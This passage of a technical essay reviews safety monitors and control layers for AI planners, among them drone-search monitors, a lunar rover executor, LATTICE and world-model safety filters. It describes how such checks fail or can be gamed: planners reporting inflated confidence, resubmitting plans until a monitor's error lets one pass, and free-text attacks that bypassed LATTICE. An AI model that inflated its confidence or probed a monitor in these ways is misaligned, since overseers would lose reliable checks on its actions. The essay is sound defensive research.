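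A meta-monitor could catch some of a monitor's failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information, incorrect thresholds and incomplete coverage among the ways monitors fail. A program can at least detect that a photograph or a weather report is old. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) suggests checking whether observations are fresh and whether the model applies to the current situation. If the evidence no longer supports the model's assumptions, the system can revise the model, gather more data, defer the decision or decline to act.

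But a sharp, recent photograph of somebody else's glasses would pass such checks. To catch the mistake, the meta-monitor would need information about whose glasses they are, which the monitor could use directly.

### The updating dilemma

If the monitor's model doesn't use the clue, the planner's misreading of it can't affect the model, but the monitor will reject some well-founded plans. For example, the glasses may really belong to the missing man, who crossed the river by a footbridge that the map doesn't show. A model that doesn't use the glasses keeps the probability that he is on the shore at 0.02, so the monitor rejects the plan to search there, even though it is now the best plan. The monitor is most likely to reject a search when the clue turns up somewhere unexpected, which is also when clues are most useful.

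Suppose drones find 100 clues in unexpected places, and 60 of them belong to the missing person. A monitor that ignores the clues rejects 60 good plans, while one that accepts the planner's interpretation of every clue approves 40 bad ones. The rise in approvals when the Notre Dame group updated its model could therefore include both well-founded plans and plans based on the planner's mistakes.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes systems in which a simpler safety layer backs up machine-learning functions. The safety layer can use outputs from the machine-learning layer and keep its guarantee against failures in the function it backs up, provided that those outputs are independent of that function. In a car, for example, a backup obstacle detector might use a learned estimate of the road's position, but not the main detector's list of obstacles. The Notre Dame update doesn't meet this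 condition, because the relevance grade affects both the model and the plan that the model checks.

Looking again with a different sensor can restore some independence. A second drone could photograph the glasses from another angle, and a person or a different model could compare the new picture with the man's description. In the calculation above, misread clues caused bad plans in 5% of cases. If the second look catches 90% of those misreadings, the share of bad plans that gets through drops from 4.5% to 0.9%. If it uses the original photograph and repeats 60% of the misreadings, the share drops only to 2.9%. Even a clear second picture may not show whose glasses they are, because many people wear similar frames.

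The monitor can also discount the clue. The Notre Dame model already gives uncertain clues less influence, but this is little protection if the estimate of certainty comes from the planner, because a confident misreading would get nearly full weight. A better discount would use information from outside the planner, such as how many people walk in the area. Suppose the planner gives a "High" grade to 90% of the missing person's belongings and 20% of similar objects that belong to others. If one in four such objects in the area is his, the chance that a highly graded one is his is

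0.25 × 0.90 / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.60

On a busy trail, where only one in 20 is his, the same grade implies a chance of 0.19. The lake shore's ratio to top would be 0.98 in the quiet area and 0.25 on the busy trail.

The model also has to detect when two reports describe the same object. If another drone photographed the same glasses and the model counted the photo as a new clue, the probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 without any new evidence about who owns them.

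A third option is to score every plan with and without the clue:

| Score without the clue | Score with the clue | What this suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The plan is reasonable whoever owns the glasses | Accept |
| Fail | Pass | The plan depends on the glasses being his | Ask a person about the glasses |
| Pass | Fail | The plan makes little use of the clue | Return it to the planner |
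| Fail | Fail | Even a genuine clue wouldn't justify the plan | Reject |

This option seems the most practical for the Notre Dame system, which can already run its model both ways. It identifies the plans for which it matters whether the clue is genuine, though it doesn't settle whether it is. It also gives the operator a question that somebody may be able to answer. For example, the man's daughter may recognise the frames in a photograph, even though she can't judge a ratio of 0.98.

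These questions take up more of the operator's attention. The earlier example had seven drones and 42 plans an hour, so if a quarter of the plans depended on a clue, the operator would get about ten questions an hour. A busy team could use a drone to look again first and ask a person only if the answer was still unclear.

### A lunar robot that relies on measurements

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed a check that disregards the planner's claims about the world. They tested it on a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plans the rover's work. In the main example, a power module has failed and the recorded spare doesn't work either. The rover could take a module from another unit that is still powered, but this would permanently damage the connector, so it needs permission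 from Earth. That permission takes about five minutes to arrive.

A separate program called the executor keeps a list of facts, each marked true, false or undecided. The list starts with trusted facts, such as the surveyed position of each unit. After that, only measurements can change it. The planner can use the base's inventory record to form guesses, but the executor never marks a fact as true based on that record or on anything the planner asserts. If sensors cannot confirm the result of an action, the executor marks that result as undecided.

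The executor applies different rules to reversible and irreversible actions. The rover may look for a spare in its recorded slot unless a condition for the action is listed as false, since a wrong guess only wastes time. It may remove a module from a powered unit only if every condition is listed as true. If any are undecided, the executor looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, while a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds.

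Huang and colleagues prove that the rover will never take an irreversible action under a false condition, whatever the planner proposes, as long as the measurements and the trusted facts are correct. The list of conditions starts out correct, and each measurement adds only correct facts. An undecided entry counts as neither true nor false. The executor also rereads the equipment's status before every action, in case it has changed. Any condition marked true on the list is therefore true.

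The researchers first tested the rule in simplified simulations with a conventional planner. The rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with correct observations, including trials where the researchers corrupted every plan with an irreversible action or made every inventory entry false. A more permissive rule, which allowed any action whose conditions weren't known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

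In 58 more detailed simulations with the language model, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided condition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. The permissive rule carried out all 21 proposals it received, eight of which were hazardous.

The caution added fairly little time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 under a rule that required confirmation before every action. In one delivery, however, a 5.7-second reading added about eight minutes because the rover had to put down its cargo first and pick it up afterwards.

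The executor does not rely on the planner's claims, but it uses the same list of facts as the planner. In the detailed simulations, 0.72% of sensor values were wrong. The simplified trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, and four in 1,000 trials at an error rate of 10%. But the errors in these trials were independent of each other. A shadow that hid several objects at once could cause related errors, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

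The planner's own mistakes can also enter the list. Some measurements are answers to questions about a camera image, and the language model that plans the work also gives these answers. A misread image could therefore lead to both a bad plan and the false fact that permits it, much like a misread clue in the drone search. Only 14 of the 5,537 sensor values that the researchers compared with the truth came from camera questions. All 14 were correct, but that is too few to show that the risk is small.

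### LATTICE and the cost of referring everything

*LATTICE* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a similar separation for software agents. The design follows a principle from IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that safety functions must be independent of control functions. The planner submits each action as a record with fields for the target, the tool and the planner's confidence. A separate program compares the record with written rules, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The planner cannot change the rules or use a tool without approval.

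The planner can report too much confidence, so the separate program calculates a cap:

effective confidence = min(planner's confidence, cap)

The cap depends on features of the action, such as whether it is irreversible, whether the system has done it before and how powerful the tool is. Suppose the planner reports 0.95 confidence for deleting a database, and the cap is 0.60. The effective confidence is then 0.60, and a person has to approve the deletion. In a test built around inflated confidence, the system automatically approved 71% of high-consequence actions without the cap and none with it.

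Calboreanu also tested LATTICE on 4,000 action sequences, 1,000 each from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and Grok-4. A simple rule based on the planner's confidence allowed between 3% and 99.8% of unsafe actions, depending on the model, while LATTICE allowed none.

However, LATTICE didn't automatically allow any safe actions either. Its rules required a specific field confirming that a system had been isolated, but the planners described the isolation in prose. LATTICE therefore blocked the actions or referred them to a person, however confident the planner was. A program that referred every action to a person without checking it would have had the same perfect safety score. Calboreanu acknowledges that the test measured safety at a very conservative setting and provides no evidence about how much the agents could do on their own.

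The test also depended on its builder's assumptions, because the program that decided which actions were unsafe had its own rules but used the same categories as LATTICE. Neither could detect a danger outside those categories. This limitation mattered in a separate set of 176 attacks, where LATTICE stopped all 142 that involved the structured fields but let through the other 34, which used free text. Calboreanu leaves free text to a separate filter.

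In another test, LATTICE allowed and carried out 6,000 of 10,000 file and process operations. None of the 6,000 was unsafe. LATTICE can therefore approve actions when the records contain the fields it needs. But the actions were constructed, and the expected verdicts came from the policy itself, so the test shows that the program followed its rules but not that the rules were right.

### What a probabilistic monitor can borrow

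Both checks are largely symbolic, because they depend on facts that are true or false, such as a module's serial number or the presence of a required field. The lost man's glasses have no serial number to confirm that they are his. A search monitor that required proof of ownership before using any clue would ignore most clues, and its safety record might look as good as LATTICE's for the same reason.

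The monitor can still restrict how the planner changes its model. For instance, it could cap the probability that a clue is genuine at 0.30 until a source other than the planner confirms the clue. With this cap applied to the glasses across the river, the lake shore would have a probability of 0.19 and the near trail 0.48, so the shore's ratio would be 0.41. If the minimum ratio were 0.5, the plan would go to a person. If the man's daughter recognised the frames, the monitor could remove the cap and approve the search.

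The lunar rule's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is useful too, but the monitor also has to account for how much time the man has left. A drone can make a two-minute detour based on an unconfirmed clue. Moving every drone to the far bank should require more evidence, even though the drones can fly back, because the man may not survive the lost hour.

In Huang and colleagues' lunar system, a false reading causes a hazardous action only if it settles a condition for an irreversible action. That guarantee doesn't hold for a probability map, where one false clue changes the score of every area. The monitor should therefore store the original map and each clue separately. Then, if the daughter says her father's frames were a different colour, the monitor can remove the glasses from the clues and recalculate every score, including those of plans it has already approved.

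## When the monitor's own model is wrong

Once the glasses are removed from its evidence, the monitor relies on its own model of the terrain and how lost people move. That model can be wrong even if it shares no errors with the planner.

### What the model leaves out

Suppose the missing man is confused, takes the searchers for strangers and keeps off the paths. The Notre Dame model, as published, has no variable for hiding. In the earlier four-cell example, trails were three times as attractive as woodland. If this man finds trails only half as attractive as woodland, the woodland's true probability is 0.56 and it is the best place to search. The model gives the woodland a probability of 0.19 and a ratio to top of 0.33, so a monitor that requires 0.5 won't approve a search there. Neither these scores nor the normalised entropy would reveal the mistake.

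An omission can also go unnoticed in a monitor's overall error rate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested monitors for a planner that pushes a simulated ball through a maze. The planner uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the results of actions. The network first compresses the camera images and the ball's position and speed into a list of numbers, called a latent. The monitor, or safety filter, checks each proposed set of five pushes and brakes the ball if it predicts a collision. The researchers placed a block somewhere in the maze in every run.

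One of the filters worked from the planner's own latent representation. To test whether that representation still encoded the block's position, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same pushes were safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the pushes in 484 pairs and accepting them in 116. The block's position was visible in the camera images but was lost when they were compressed into the latent representation.

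The researchers had used conformal calibration to keep the filter from accepting more than 2% of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8%. However, it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Wall collisions were more common, so they largely determined the overall rate. A filter with a separate network, trained only to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Adding the same safety training to the world model itself helped much less.

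A search model could have the same weakness. It might rank locations well for hikers, who make up many of the records, but badly for the few people who hide. A search team should therefore check the model's accuracy separately for each kind of lost person, although rare kinds will have few past cases to check against.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

The Notre Dame rule becomes stricter as the model's distribution becomes more peaked. This makes sense if the peak is in the right place, but an error in the model can also create a peak.

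Suppose both trails in the four-cell example run beside streams and the model counts their attraction twice, as it could for a path along a lake shore. Each trail then has an affinity of 9 instead of 3. The near trail's probability rises from 0.58 to 0.67, and the normalised entropy falls from 0.75 to 0.61. With the illustrative thresholds used earlier, the ratio needed for acceptance rises from 0.47 to 0.52. The woodland's ratio drops from 0.33 to 0.11, so the monitor rejects a plan to search there instead of sending it to a person.

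Most of the damage in this case comes from the lower ratio, which would have failed the old thresholds too. The stricter rule adds to the damage because a plan with a ratio of 0.50 and a good enough rank would have passed under the old thresholds but now needs a person's approval.

An experiment with a simulated robot shows how poorly a model's own uncertainty can track danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, had the robot cross a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, the planner compared 50 possible sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost:

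cost = distance to the goal + λ × risk

A larger λ gives the risk more weight. Wang kept the planner and the world model the same and changed only the measure of risk. The first measure was the model's uncertainty, calculated from how much the predictions of several copies of the model differed. The others were the shortest distance to an obstacle measured by the robot's laser sensor, the estimated time to a collision, and a small network trained on records of past collisions.

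| Measure of risk | Collisions, λ = 0 | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Network trained on collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | – |
| Shortest laser distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The AUC is the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen collision case a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe case, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

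The uncertainty measure failed because it was highest where the future was hard to predict, for instance where an obstacle was out of view, rather than close to obstacles, where collisions happen. Its correlation with closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. A robot that avoids unpredictable places may therefore take a narrow passage where the model's copies all make similar predictions but there is very little room for error.

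With 200 runs per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% could be partly due to chance, but the penalty clearly didn't produce the large reduction that the other measures did. The laser's perfect AUC is unsurprising, since a collision is by definition a distance of zero. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and a small change in position can turn a safe path into a crash. In simpler settings, penalties on uncertainty work better.

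The result shows why the Notre Dame rule needs a test, but it doesn't show that the rule fails, because the rule uses normalised entropy, which is a different measure from disagreement between copies of a model. Wang recommends comparing any such measure with real outcomes on separate data before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement between copies would have failed both tests. For the Notre Dame monitor, researchers could take past searches and check whether the model ranked the person's actual location higher when its entropy was low. If it didn't, low entropy would be no reason to tighten the thresholds.

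### Many tries at the same check

If a planner submits ten bad plans to a monitor with a 5% false acceptance rate, and the monitor's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 bad plans, it is 92%.

In practice, the tries are only partly independent. If the planner proposes Lake-5 again with better reasons, the Notre Dame score stays the same because it depends on the area, not the argument. But each different area the planner proposes is another chance to find an error in the map, such as a missing river.

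How much this matters depends on how often the planner has a good plan to offer. Suppose the monitor accepts 5% of bad plans and 80% of good ones, and the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes:

| Share of proposals that are bad | Ends with a bad plan, one try | Ends with a bad plan, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 36% |

Resubmission is nearly harmless for a planner that is usually right. It is dangerous when a clue doesn't point to any particular area, because almost every proposal is then a guess, and which guess goes ahead depends on the monitor's errors.

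A planner that can look up the monitor's scores can find these errors without any refusals. Suppose 20 areas each have a true ratio to top of 0.30, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each area has about a 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, but there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 does. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the same effect inside planners, where a search for the best action can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

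Calibration doesn't automatically protect against errors in the monitor's model. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and their guarantee covers dangerous actions drawn the same way. A planner doesn't propose actions at random, and extending the guarantee to its proposals remains future work.

Engineers could make the monitor stricter to allow for several tries. Keeping the total chance of a false acceptance at 5% over ten independent tries requires a rate of about 0.5% per try. In the maze, lowering the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% raised the share of safe actions refused from 11% to 25% for the filter with the separate network, and from 20% to 56% for the filter that used the planner's latent.

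Limiting the number of tries and then involving a person would usually be better. The alert should list the refused plans, because an operator may learn more from seeing that this is the fourth area proposed for the same clue than from seeing the fourth area's score.

### When the monitor stops good plans

A filter can refuse safe actions because its information doesn't separate them from dangerous ones. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues divided the latents into 100 groups of similar situations and the actions into nine groups. Each combination of a latent group and an action group is a cell. They calculated the overlap, the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

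A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no dangerous action in the data must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action, along with all the safe actions in those cells. The overlap, which is the share of safe actions in such cells, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions the filter can refuse. It was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent, 94% to 96% for the world model with added safety training, and 44% to 46% for the separate network.

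The working filters did much better than this, because they could give different verdicts within a cell and were allowed a 2% miss rate. They refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe actions respectively. The researchers then let the planner try to reach its goals with each filter in place:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 48% |
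| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| World model with safety training | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate network | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| Exact positions, for reference | 74% | 22% | 3% |

The first two columns of figures cover the 109 runs in which the goal was reachable, and the last covers all 150 runs.

The filter on the planner's latent refused fewer than a third of safe actions in the recorded data but stopped the planner in 61% of runs. One likely reason is that refusals repeat, because after the ball brakes, the planner is in almost the same situation and may propose almost the same push. A drone planner could get stuck similarly if the monitor refused its plan without returning a reason.

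With the filter that used the separate network, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and collisions fell from 48% to 7% of runs. Even a filter given the exact positions of the ball and block rejected 26% of safe actions in the recorded data, more than the filter with the separate network did, so how often a filter rejects safe actions also depends on how it learns. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the percentages could be very different with others.

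### Missed dangers and false alarms in driving

For a self-driving car, the trade-off between these errors depends on how well the monitor predicts what other people will do. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for harmful prediction failures. Suppose the software predicts that another car will stay in its lane. The detector should raise an alarm if that car turns into the self-driving car's path, but not if it turns away, because the prediction is then just as wrong but harmless.

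The detector distinguishes the two cases using the planner's cost, which is higher when the situation is worse. It samples possible futures from the prediction software and calculates the cost of each. When the predicted time arrives, it raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of the sampled costs.

On 2,568 hand-labelled short stretches of simulated driving, the detector missed 7.9% of harmful failures and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other stretches. An alarm based on how unlikely the other car's movement was, whether or not the movement was harmful, missed 24.5% and raised false alarms on 45.9%. But only 3.5% of the stretches contained a harmful failure, so even the better detector would have raised about five false alarms for every two correct ones.

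Farid and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false alarm rate and another on the miss rate, but the two limits always add up to 100%. For example, suppose a failure is an actual cost in the top 5% of predicted costs, and the detector raises an alarm only if the actual cost exceeds all of 59 sampled costs. The false alarm rate is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, but the limit on the miss rate is about 95%. When the researchers set the detector to miss at most 5% of failures, it missed 13.9%. The proof still holds, because it counts only the top 5% of costs as failures, while the people who labelled the data used a broader definition of harm.

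This detector reacts once a prediction has started to go wrong. A later monitor by an overlapping group at NVIDIA and two universities checks the plan in advance. In *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate each nearby vehicle's reachable set, which is all the places it could be at a given moment. If the self-driving car's planned path enters one of these sets, the monitor flags the plan as unsafe.

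A set that includes every physically possible movement is very large, since it covers even a car that suddenly accelerates through a red light. The NVIDIA monitor instead uses software that predicts several likely paths and draws an ellipse around each predicted position. It chooses the smallest ellipses that together contain the required probability, then enlarges them by a factor from conformal calibration.

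The monitor can also lower its trust in the predictions during the drive. It starts by assigning a probability of one half to each of two trust levels, full (1) and little (0.3). After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the level that better explains where the other vehicle went. Lower average trust makes the ellipses larger. In some versions, the monitor switches to worst-case sets when average trust is below 0.75. Average trust starts at 0.65, so these versions presumably begin with worst-case sets and switch to the ellipses as the predictions prove accurate.

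The researchers trained the prediction software on driving in Singapore and tested the monitor there and in Boston. The recorded drives contained no unsafe plans, so they made some by altering the car's path to make it reach a crossing point at the same time as another vehicle.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans missed, Singapore | Safe plans flagged, Singapore | Unsafe plans missed, Boston | Safe plans flagged, Boston |
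|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated predictions | 33% | 1% | 52% | 1% |
| Calibrated sets | 3% | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| Calibrated sets with adjustable trust | 0% | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Calibrated sets, switching to the worst case | 0% | 24% | 0% | 21% |
| Worst case only | 0% | 44% | 0% | 45% |

The uncalibrated predictions were overconfident. Their ellipses should have contained the other vehicle's true position 99% of the time, but in Singapore they did so only 55% of the time. Calibration corrected most of this, but the calibrated monitor was less cautious in Boston, where its model was worse. It missed about four times as large a share of unsafe plans there as in Singapore, and flagged fewer safe ones.

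Adjusting the trust helped because the level of trust depends on how well earlier predictions matched what happened, not on the confidence assigned to them. A search monitor could similarly lower its trust in the map when confirmed clues keep turning up in places the map rates as unlikely. It would adjust much more slowly than a monitor in a car, which gets new observations continually, because a search may produce only two or three confirmed clues in a day.

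The true miss rates may be higher than the zeros in the table. The published miss rates are all multiples of 1/33 for Singapore and 1/54 for Boston, which suggests that there were only 33 unsafe plans for Singapore and 54 for Boston. A monitor that missed none of 33 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The artificial collisions may also have been easier to predict than real ones.

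False alarms would be a serious problem on the road, where nearly all plans are safe. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that flags 9% of safe plans raises roughly 90 false alarms for each real danger it detects. Braking for every false alarm would make the car unusable, and sudden braking is dangerous too.

### Checking the model's assumptions during use

A monitor can check whether the conditions its model depends on still hold, instead of waiting for the model to make bad predictions. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers can prove in advance that the vehicle will keep a safe distance, but only under certain assumptions. For instance, the vehicle must respond to commands as the model predicts, and its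 sonar error must stay within a set limit. A strong current or murky water could break either assumption.

The assumptions that matter change with the situation. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the key assumption is that it hasn't missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the key assumptions are that the obstacle is real and that the measured distance is right. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore write a logical formula that selects the relevant assumptions, estimate the probability that each holds, and combine the estimates.

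*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) tested this on the simulated underwater vehicle and on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill. Each system had two assumptions, and the simplest method multiplied their estimated probabilities. The product predicted whether the system would stay safe with an AUC of 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the better of the two separate estimates.

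The combined estimate could still be too optimistic. For the car, it exceeded the actual rate of safe outcomes by up to 0.18 in some ranges. Tuning the estimates to be more cautious hardly reduced this gap, because one of them became less cautious when its confidence was at least 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such estimates for early warning and not for the final decision on safety.

The Notre Dame model also has assumptions that a search team could list and review: the man is on foot, the last sighting was really him, the map shows every river and bridge, and he is still in the region. If these have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 and are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 0.65. An operator who saw that figure beside a high-confidence score would have good reason to phone the witness again. But the list can include only assumptions that someone thought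 of, so it would not have helped with the man who hides unless the team had considered that possibility.

### Testing the monitor and keeping records

The monitor's logic can be wrong even when its assumptions are right. For example, the position paper on the underwater vehicle correctly states in its text that missed obstacles matter when the vehicle has detected none, but its printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false detections. A monitor built from that formula would not account for missed obstacles when the vehicle reported a clear path.

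Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that flaws like this can silently allow unsafe actions or block good ones, and they recommend testing a cognition envelope as a safety component in its own right. Many useful tests don't require knowing where the lost person is. If engineers delete the only bridge over an impassable river, the probability that the person is on the far bank should fall. If they increase the elapsed time, no place should become harder to reach. Renaming Lake-5 should change nothing. Such tests would catch many programming errors, but a model that ignores the possibility that the person is hiding would still pass them.

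The group also recommends recording the inputs, checks, confidence and outcome of each decision so that engineers and regulators can examine them later. For the failures described here, the record should also include the map version, the thresholds in use, any plans the monitor had already refused for the same clue, and where searchers eventually found the person. Engineers could then check whether maps with lower entropy were more accurate and whether bad plans tended to pass on a third or fourth try.

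These records have a gap because rejected searches produce no results. If the monitor rejects a plan to search the lake shore and the man is never found, nobody learns whether he was there. A team with a spare drone could fill part of this gap by flying a few rejected plans, chosen at random from those that are safe and need few resources. Without such searches, a monitor that wrongly rules out the lake shore could keep doing so for years, because its records would contain few cases that reveal the error.
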